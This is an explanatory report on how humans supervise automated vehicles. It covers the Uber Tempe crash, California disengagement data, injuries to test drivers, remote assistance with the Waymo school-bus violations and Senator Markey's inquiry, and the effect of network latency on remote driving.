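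UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, uses the term "transition demand" for the notice telling a Level 3 driver to take over. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, which rules out sleeping.

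Ten seconds is more than three times the average of 2.80 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found for automation at Level 3 and above. It is also longer than the times researchers use to create emergencies. *Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction*, a 2025 Leeds experiment with hands-off Level 2 driving, treated three seconds to a collision as highly critical and five as enough for most drivers.

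A Level 3 car can give its driver ten seconds' notice of a foreseeable limit, such as the end of the motorway, but not of another car cutting in just ahead. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, even after it has asked the driver to take over. In mixed traffic, the car still has to handle sudden mistakes by human drivers without its driver's help.

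### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was alone in the car. The table gives the main events from the NTSB's reconstruction. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
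|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Using lidar, the system classifies her variously as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
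| 1 | Is still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the driver is steering | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had detected her in time, but its software never recognized that she was walking across the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had also designed the system without allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

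Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if the braking it was allowed to use could prevent the collision altogether, not just reduce its force. Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with such emergencies, but expected her to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

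The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend before the crash site would have stopped the car in time. Full braking 2.72 seconds after the bend would still have slowed the car to roughly 15 mph by the crash site, by a simple calculation from the NTSB's figures for speed, distance and braking.

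Investigators named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had removed or neglected several other protections:

- About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test vehicles. It gave the remaining person a tablet for noting unusual events, a job that the second person had done on a laptop.
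- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could receive conflicting commands.
- It had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy.
- It had no safety department and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing.

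Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A camera now tracked the driver's gaze, sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The old policy had allowed ten hours of driving, but Uber now limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

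The company also removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

### Tesla's monitors

Tesla's first on-board monitors in Austin sat in the front passenger seat. A monitor there can watch the road and notice a fault, but has no pedals and can at most order a stop or reach across for the wheel. This makes the last two steps of a takeover much harder than for a safety driver behind the wheel.

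By August 2026, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The same day, it sent out dozens of its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026, *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin*), so nobody riding in one can take over the driving.

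One million miles is about a quarter of what Waymo's fleet drove each week in February. At the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo's driverless cars, a fleet would have only one or two crashes serious enough to report to the police over that distance. The total is therefore little evidence of whether Tesla removed its monitors at the right time, because that depends on how often rare and serious failures occur.

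### What disengagement reports count

Since 2014, California has collected data on what its reports call disengagements, when the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. Companies with testing permits drove more than nine million miles on the state's public roads in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

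The reports show how much and where each company tests, and the circumstances in which its safety drivers took over. They do not cover simulation, private roads, testing in other states or systems below Level 3. Companies also do not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so a company's figures may leave out its largest commercial service.

The California DMV does not intend the disengagement reports to be used to compare companies. One company may test on quiet suburban streets and another in a crowded city centre. A company can also lower its disengagement rate by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

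Another problem with using disengagements to measure safety is that they depend on the safety driver noticing mistakes. If the driver misses a mistake and nothing happens, no takeover is counted. An inattentive driver can therefore make a system look better than it is, and this becomes more likely as takeovers become rarer. A falling disengagement rate may mean that the software has improved, that safety drivers have become complacent, or both.

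In February 2026 the department proposed to replace these reports with other measures and expected to finalise the rules that year. Companies would report system failures that affect driving, vehicles that get stuck during driverless testing, and hard braking, among other things. Braking would count as hard if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can record this whether or not the safety driver is paying attention. But companies would report hard braking only on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city streets.

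### Injured test drivers

Hard braking can also hurt the person supervising the car. TechCrunch obtained data from the US workplace safety agency on injuries among test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. One test driver missed 175 days of work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Another driver's hand was caught in a fast-turning steering wheel, which bent it until he heard a crack.

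According to Mogg's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Waymo's contractor Transdev reported 11 of the test drivers' injuries in 2025. In at least two cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described sudden stops for debris that did not exist and when the whole automated system shut down. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Waymo also pointed to the distance it had driven with human operators.

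The reported totals do not include an injury rate per mile or per hour of work, so they cannot show whether the job is more dangerous than other driving jobs. They do show the harm from the false alarms that Uber tried to avoid with its one-second delay. A system that brakes at every possible hazard may injure the people inside, but if it waits for confirmation, it may hit someone outside. The hand injury points to a similar conflict. Uber told its safety drivers to hover their hands above the steering wheel so that they could take over quickly, but this put their hands close to a wheel that can turn without warning.

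### Cameras, second crew members and shorter shifts

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would probably have triggered an alarm in Tempe well before the crash, given how often and how long the safety driver looked down. It is less useful when a driver watches the road but isn't ready to act. In the Leeds experiment, drivers looked at most hazards just as early under automation but responded later, and a gaze camera would not have detected the difference. An alarm that waits several seconds may also sound too late, because a car at 45 mph travels about 60 metres in three seconds.

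A second crew member can spot hazards the driver has missed and take over the note-taking. The NTSB suggested that the second person's presence also reminds the driver to do the job. But a crew member in the passenger seat usually has to tell the driver about a missed hazard before the driver can respond, and two people may each rely on the other to keep watch. Companies also have to pay a second wage for every test car, which gives them a reason to drop the role as their fleets grow.

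Shorter shifts reduce fatigue but help less with attention. In the simulator experiments, detection declined within 40 minutes, well before the two-hour break in Uber's new schedule. The Tempe crash happened about 19 minutes after the safety driver last switched the system on, and investigators found no sign of fatigue. A two-person crew could swap seats every 20 or 30 minutes. The simulator results support trying this, but only a trial on real roads could show whether it works.

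All three remedies depend on a person responding in time, so safety drivers also need an independent emergency braking system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash with its standard system switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse, but it would not have depended on the safety driver watching the road.

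## How remote assistants help a driverless vehicle

A safety driver watches the road for the whole trip. Once a company removes the safety driver, the closest replacement is a remote assistant, who usually knows nothing about a trip until the car sends a question. The assistant then has seconds to understand what is happening on a street that may be thousands of miles away.

### From the car's question to its decision

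An automated driving system requests assistance when it is unsure about something. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car needs to know which lane they close. Aurora's driverless trucks ask for help with unusual road closures, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), one of several company letters that a US senator published. In its own letter, Waymo wrote that its cars also ask as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently proceed. May Mobility's vehicles ask before they do anything outside their pre-approved driving behaviour.

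The car sends video with its request for help. Raw sensor data would overload a mobile connection, so software on the car encodes it, and software in the control room decodes it for display. Waymo's system then passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of request. Tesla's software assigns each request to an assistant, so assistants cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

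A Waymo assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. The drawing makes a cluttered scene easier to read, but it shows only what the car has recognised, so an assistant who relies on it too much may repeat the car's mistake.

A remote assistant's answer can range from a single word to a complete path. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists four forms of assistance: correcting what the car perceives, planning a path with it, placing waypoints, and specifying a trajectory. The table adds a fifth, giving permission, which several companies use.

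| Form of answer | Example | What the car still does |
|---|---|---|
| Label or fact | These cones close the left lane | Plans a way past them and drives it |
| Permission | Approval of a manoeuvre the car has proposed | Decides when it is safe to start |
| Choice of lane or path | Two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area | Times the lane changes and drives them |
| Waypoints | A few points around a parked truck | Turns the points into a path and sets its speed |
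| Trajectory | A path and the speed along it | Checks the path and follows it |

The car keeps working while it waits. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an assistant answers, for instance because the obstacle moves away. When an assistant does answer, the advice arrives within seconds of the request on average.

The car then checks the advice against what its sensors detect. In one Waymo video, an assistant suggests a route and the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Motional says that its vehicles will not carry out a suggested manoeuvre if an object is in the way. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

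This check can fail when the advice concerns something the car would otherwise avoid. Shi and colleagues point out that if an assistant says it is safe to drive through an area where the system has detected an object, the car may ignore the object and be less able to avoid a collision. They conclude that the assistant must keep watching whenever a car follows advice to go somewhere its own system would not have gone.

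If a Waymo car accepts the advice and drives on, the assistant returns to the pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. If the car still cannot proceed, Waymo may send a local incident technician. An Aurora truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

Hans and Walter argue that assistance is a last resort because the car has to stop before anyone can help, which may hold up traffic. It also works poorly for long stretches of road. If lane markings are missing for several miles, an assistant can only help the vehicle past one obstacle at a time, while a remote driver could drive the whole distance. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and the paper's main example is a motorway truck. Waymo says its cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for help, so they do not always have to stop. Motional's account is closer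 to Hans and Walter's, since its vehicles are usually stopped or moving very slowly when they get help.

### Joining a scene halfway through

Situation awareness is knowing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver builds it up throughout the trip, but a remote assistant starts with none. The assistant has not seen, for example, whether the vehicle ahead arrived ten seconds or ten minutes ago. They can rewind the video to recover some of that history, but the live scene keeps changing in the meantime.

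Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how quickly people can build this picture in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

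The researchers studied drivers who take over from automation, but their participants, like remote assistants, had to understand an unfamiliar scene from a screen. An assistant should need less time to identify which lane is closed by cones than to work out where all the nearby cars are. Judging whether there is a safe gap in moving traffic would probably take longer, and the gap might close before the answer arrived. Waymo says its requests to assistants are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time, and it leaves that to the car.

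Expectations can also mislead an assistant. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. An assistant who has answered "no" to the same question many times in a row may therefore be more likely to miss a case where the answer is "yes". Only the companies' own records could show whether this happens in their control rooms.

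Time pressure makes both problems worse. A stationary car is in less danger than a moving one, but it may be blocking a lane, with a passenger inside and drivers honking behind it. Motional evaluates its assistants partly on how long they take to connect to a vehicle and resolve its request. This is a sensible way to find slow staff or poor software, but it may also discourage assistants from rewatching the video.

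Remote assistants avoid one of the safety driver's main problems because they don't have to watch hours of uneventful driving. They can still get tired, and their schedules differ widely between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work for just under seven hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours a shift at their desks.

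Some companies have staff practice handling difficult scenes. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes time on a closed course. May Mobility trains staff with simulations of requests that were handled poorly. This practice should help staff with familiar kinds of scenes, but it cannot show them what happened in the minutes before a particular request.

### Monitoring, assisting, intervening and driving

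The terms for remote work matter because they identify who is driving. Under SAE's standard J3016, advice counts as remote assistance only if it responds to an event and helps a driverless vehicle continue a trip when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The table compares assistance with monitoring, intervention and driving.

| Type of remote work | What the person does | Who performs the driving task |
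|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Observes the vehicle and its surroundings | The automated driving system |
| Assistance | Gives information, advice or permission | The automated driving system |
| Intervention | Orders a safe stop, releases a stopped vehicle or switches the system off | The automated driving system, unless the person switches it off |
| Driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates | The remote driver |

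Shi and colleagues would reduce these four types to two. They regard monitoring as part of both assistance and driving, since people can watch effectively only if they know what they are looking for. They also count some interventions as assistance, such as switching off a vehicle after noticing a defect.

One way to distinguish assistance from driving is to look at what the vehicle does with the person's input. An automated driving system senses its surroundings, plans a path and speed, and then operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. The person is assisting if the system uses the input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes directly to the controls.

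The equipment in a control room does not determine whether the person using it is assisting a car or driving it. Shi and colleagues describe a car that has stopped for what may be only a shadow. A person in the control room could turn a steering wheel to show whether they would go around it. If the car uses that movement only to interpret the object, and then plans its own path, the person has assisted it without driving it.

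Tesla's remote staff normally advise the car or change its path, but as a last resort they can take direct control, which is remote driving even if it lasts only long enough to clear a junction. They can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and the system limits them to 10 mph.

Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but one of its tools is hard to classify. The tool lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move a short distance onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used it outside training. Under the test Shi and colleagues propose, the classification depends on whether the command goes through the car's planning software or straight to its controls, which is unclear from Waymo's description.

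Whether a remote operator is driving or assisting affects what the law can reasonably require of each party. A remote driver needs a driver's skills and must pay attention throughout, because a lapse can directly cause a crash. When the operator only assists, the automated system carries out the manoeuvre, so its developer has to ensure that it can recognise and reject dangerous advice. German law, for example, requires the vehicle to check a remote supervisor's proposal and reject it if it might endanger someone.

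A remote assistant who wrongly says that a road is open may contribute to a crash without operating the vehicle's controls. A law that imposes duties only on people who drive will not cover this kind of error.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. He asked what their remote staff may do, how often they help, where they work, and how the companies train and screen them. He also asked about cybersecurity and any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

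All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

| Company | Where its assistants work | Response on how often they help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Said that the frequency varies |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Called the figure confidential and potentially misleading |
| Motional | Nevada | Gave a breakdown by type of problem, but no rate |
| Nuro | United States | Gave no figure, citing security, privacy and confidentiality |
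| Tesla | Texas and California | Left the question out of its reply |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Said that the rate per mile had fallen, but gave no figure |
| Zoox | United States | Did not disclose it |

Markey's office argues that the public needs to know how often the vehicles request remote help to judge how autonomous they are. May Mobility replied that companies do not measure this in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of its system, because the cars resolve most requests themselves before a remote assistant responds.

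Both objections have some merit, and a cautious car that requests help often may be safer than one that seldom does. But Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would exclude requests that the cars resolved on their own, and Waymo did not provide it either. Companies measure requests differently, which is a reason to agree on a definition, but a regulator could still track one company's figures over time.

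In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped vehicles around unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Its vehicles have probably improved at this task, but without a rate, such as requests per mile, readers cannot tell whether they request help less often overall.

The companies also gave few direct answers to the question about crashes and near misses. Motional said its remote staff had not contributed to any. Aurora answered that its assistants only give advice and do not operate the truck, and May Mobility gave a similar reply. Markey had included advice in his question, so neither of these two replies answered it.

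Waymo was the only company with assistants outside the United States. About half of its assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects that road rules differ between countries, that foreign law may apply to the data, and that a longer connection adds delay. Motional also has a few assistants without an American licence, because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

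Waymo said in its public response, *Advice, not control*, that all its assistants undergo background checks, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Its Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and emergency services, works only in the United States. Waymo also rejected Markey's comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end.

A local driving licence shows that someone once learned the local rules. This could matter for school buses, for example, because many countries do not require traffic to stop for them. But a company can teach and test those rules without requiring a licence. Comparing error rates at Waymo's American and Philippine centres on the same types of question would be much more informative than checking who holds a licence. Federal investigators have described only one mistake by a Waymo assistant in detail, and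 it was made in Michigan.

### The school bus in Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. Drivers must wait because a child may be crossing out of their sight. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule repeatedly in the autumn of 2025.

In one of the first cases to attract attention, a driverless car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove across the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025), the US vehicle safety regulator. The agency opened an inquiry on 17 October.

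In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release that it had deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The report covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

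Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it could finish installing a correction on 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December. But by then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

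The case involving a remote assistant occurred after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts from its investigation (HWY26FH007). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

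An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".

The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Altogether, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave that answer.

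Waymo's November correction might not have prevented the January incident. It was meant to keep a car waiting once the system had recognised a school bus with active signals. In January, the car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the signals were active, and the assistant answered incorrectly.

The NTSB's account mentions a later case on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the board added a 25 March case to its investigation.

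On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the correction, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is also trying to establish what caused the later violations. According to the public record, the 12 January violation happened because an assistant gave a wrong answer and the car then decided to proceed, but the record does not show how many of the others involved an assistant.

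### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. In the Austin case, the car accepted a wrong answer and broke a law that protects children. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' claim, and the case does disprove the broadest version of it.

The claim may still be true for physical hazards that the car can detect for itself, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. Most of the companies' examples are of this kind. In its recall report, Waymo noted that its cars could still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions while passing a school bus. The car in Austin may therefore have checked that its path was clear and found nothing wrong with the advice, but this check would not have protected a child hidden behind the bus.

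A car has more difficulty checking an answer about what something means. It requests help because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for overruling the reply. Suppose cars ask whether the signals are active on 1,000 stopped school buses, 600 of which have active signals, and assistants answer correctly 98% of the time. The assistants will wrongly answer "no" for 12 of the 600 active buses and correctly answer "no" for 392 of the other 400. Only about 3% of the "no" answers are wrong, but cars that act on them will still pass 12 buses illegally.

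The car could require two assistants to answer "no" independently. With these invented numbers, both would be wrong for about one active bus in 2,500. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake. The car could also wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded away, whatever the assistant says. It would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind an inactive bus, but a short delay matters little compared with the risk of hitting a child.

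When the NTSB began its investigation, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's December recall had failed to fully address the problem. He expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and asked what could be done to improve safety in the meantime. The school district had already proposed keeping the cars off the road at the times when children board and leave buses.

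Waymo's defence is partly that human drivers do the same thing. Before it decided on the recall, its safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses. Five drivers did so around its car on East Oltorf Street. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Later changes may have worked, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count from the cars' own cameras.

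The comparison with human drivers also leaves out how a mistake can spread. A driver's misjudgement affects one car, but a badly worded question or a poor camera view can mislead every assistant who receives the same kind of request. A fix can spread too, because Waymo can change the question or the rule for the whole fleet at once. To know whether a change has worked, Waymo would have to count how often assistants gave wrong answers and how often the cars accepted them. Markey did not ask directly for either number, but a regulator could require both.

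## Driving from a distance and the limits of the network link

In the school bus case, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, but the car still did its own steering and braking. A remote driver takes over the steering and braking. The driver watches the street on a screen, and the video and the driver's commands travel over a mobile network, so the driver always reacts to a slightly outdated view of the road.

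### Where the delay comes from

A driver in the car turns the wheel and feels the car respond almost at once. For a remote driver, the same exchange passes through seven stages, each of which adds delay.

| Stage | What happens | What can make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera captures a picture | A low frame rate (at 30 pictures a second, they are 33 milliseconds apart) |
| Encoding | Software on the car compresses the video | More cameras or sharper pictures |
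| Uplink | The car sends the video over the network | A weak signal or many other users nearby |
| Display | Software in the control room unpacks the video and shows it | Holding pictures back to smooth out uneven delay |
| Human reaction | The driver notices, decides and moves | Surprise, fatigue or a poor picture |
| Downlink | The network carries the command to the car | A weak signal, although commands contain little data |
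| Actuation | The car moves its steering or brakes | Slow mechanical parts |

Latency is the delay between something happening at one end of the link and its arrival at the other. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency, and his office published the one-way figures below, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
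| Aurora | None given | None given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Tesla | None given | None given |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for those abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |

Motional's delay is probably longer from the vehicle than to it because the car has to compress and send video, while a reply can be a few numbers. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer.

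The companies may not have timed the same stages. Waymo counts the time needed to transmit information but not the time an assistant spends thinking. None of the seven said in its letter exactly which stages its figure covers. Six of them use the link only to give advice. Tesla, the only one whose staff drive cars remotely, gave no figure.

Markey's office objects to Waymo's overseas centres partly because their delay is 100 milliseconds longer. Waymo replied in a letter to Markey that distance matters much less than network routing, and that its two US sites have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. But signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, while the roughly 12,000 kilometres between Arizona and the Philippines adds at least 60. Distance therefore accounts for more than half of the extra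 delay, and better routing could remove only the rest.

### What a delay does to braking and steering

Motional is the only company with a published delay for each direction, and the two add up to a round trip of 380 milliseconds. Its staff do not drive the vehicles, but the figure is a reasonable example of a link in everyday use. The table shows how far a car travels in that time and compares the stopping distances of an on-board driver and a remote driver, assuming both take one second to react and then brake at 7 metres per second squared.

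| Speed | Distance covered in 380 ms | Stopping distance, driver on board | Stopping distance, remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 1.7 m | 5.9 m | 7.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 5.3 m | 28 m | 33 m |
| 110 km/h | 11.6 m | 97 m | 109 m |

At 10 mph, the delay in the network link adds less than half a car's length to the stopping distance, which is enough to hit a post but seldom enough to cause serious harm. The delay adds more than a car's length at 50 km/h, enough for the car to hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped just short of.

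Delay causes a different problem in steering, which consists of many small corrections. Suppose a car is y metres from the middle of its lane, and the driver steers so that it moves back at k × y metres per second. If the driver acts on a view that is T seconds old, the car's position follows the equation y′(t) = −k·y(t − T). The car returns to the middle without overshooting only if k × T is no more than 1/e (about 0.37). Above that limit, it weaves from side to side. The swings die out if k × T is below π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is higher.

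If an on-board driver has a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the strongest correction that avoids overshooting moves the car back at 1.2 metres per second for each metre of error. Adding 0.38 seconds of network delay lowers this to 0.54 metres per second. A remote driver therefore has to correct less than half as strongly, which means driving more slowly or leaving more room. A remote driver who corrects as strongly as an on-board driver will weave, and the swings will grow if the total delay exceeds about 1.3 seconds. Real cars respond to the wheel less directly than these calculations assume, so their limits are tighter.

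In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people operating a mechanical arm adapted to delays of a second or more by moving the arm a little, waiting to see the result, and then moving it again. A remote driver can use this method to free a stuck car, but not to join moving traffic.

### What experiments have found

Markey (2026) told the companies that a latency of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance. The figure comes from *Teleoperation* (2019), in which Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive several scenarios in a simulator with different delays. Their driving had already deteriorated at about 300 milliseconds, and they became less confident in remote driving as the study went on.

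Markey's office later wrote that research suggests a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because Neumeier and colleagues measured how well people controlled a simulated car, not how often remote drivers crash on real roads. The effect of a delay also depends on speed and on how much room the driver has. A delay that is tolerable in an empty car park may be too long for a narrow street with parked cars on both sides.

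The 300-millisecond figure applies even less well to advice. A stopped car covers no distance while it waits, and an exchange with a Waymo assistant takes seconds. An extra 100 milliseconds would make a five-second exchange 2% longer. The scene may change during the exchange, but the car checks the advice against its own sensors before it moves. According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

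The office asks whether latency contributed to the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. This seems unlikely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where the typical delay would have been about 150 milliseconds. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture delayed by that much would have shown the same thing.

### Uneven delay and lost data

The delay also varies around the typical figure. At 50 km/h, a picture that is 100 milliseconds old shows the car 1.4 metres behind its true position, and one that is 500 milliseconds old, May Mobility's worst case, shows it 6.9 metres behind. Neumeier and colleagues did not find that variable delay consistently made driving worse, although drivers might be expected to cope better with a steady lag.

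Software in the control room can even out the delay by holding back pictures that arrive early, but to even out delays of up to 500 milliseconds, it would have to show every picture 500 milliseconds late. If it waits for less time, the video will occasionally freeze.

The network carries video in small packets, and some never arrive. The control room can ask the car to resend a lost packet, which takes at least another round trip, or continue without it. Most compressed video records only what has changed since the previous picture, so one missing packet can blur part of the image until the car sends a complete picture. Nuro told Markey that its system adapts to network conditions to reduce such disruptions.

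Commands can also arrive late. If a remote driver presses the accelerator to enter a gap in traffic, the command may reach the car after the gap has closed. May Mobility's cars reject expired commands. A car that is only receiving advice can wait for a new message, but one being driven remotely has to do something in the meantime, such as hold its steering angle or slow down.

### Seeing the street through a screen

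Even with a perfect connection, a remote driver gets less information than someone in the car. The remote driver cannot feel the car tilt, lose grip or touch a kerb. Flat screens make distances harder to judge, and objects close to the car may fall outside the cameras' view. Engineers can add cameras, but the extra video shares the same uplink, so widening the view may reduce detail or add delay. Sound also helps, for instance in locating a siren, and Zoox's remote staff can hear what the car's microphones pick up.

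A predictive display reduces the effect of delay by marking where the car will be when the driver's next command reaches it. Software can calculate this position quite accurately from the car's speed and the commands already sent, but it cannot predict other people's movements as accurately. During a 380-millisecond delay, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about half a metre, and may stop or turn back. The display therefore helps more with steering along a kerb than with avoiding a child who runs into the road.

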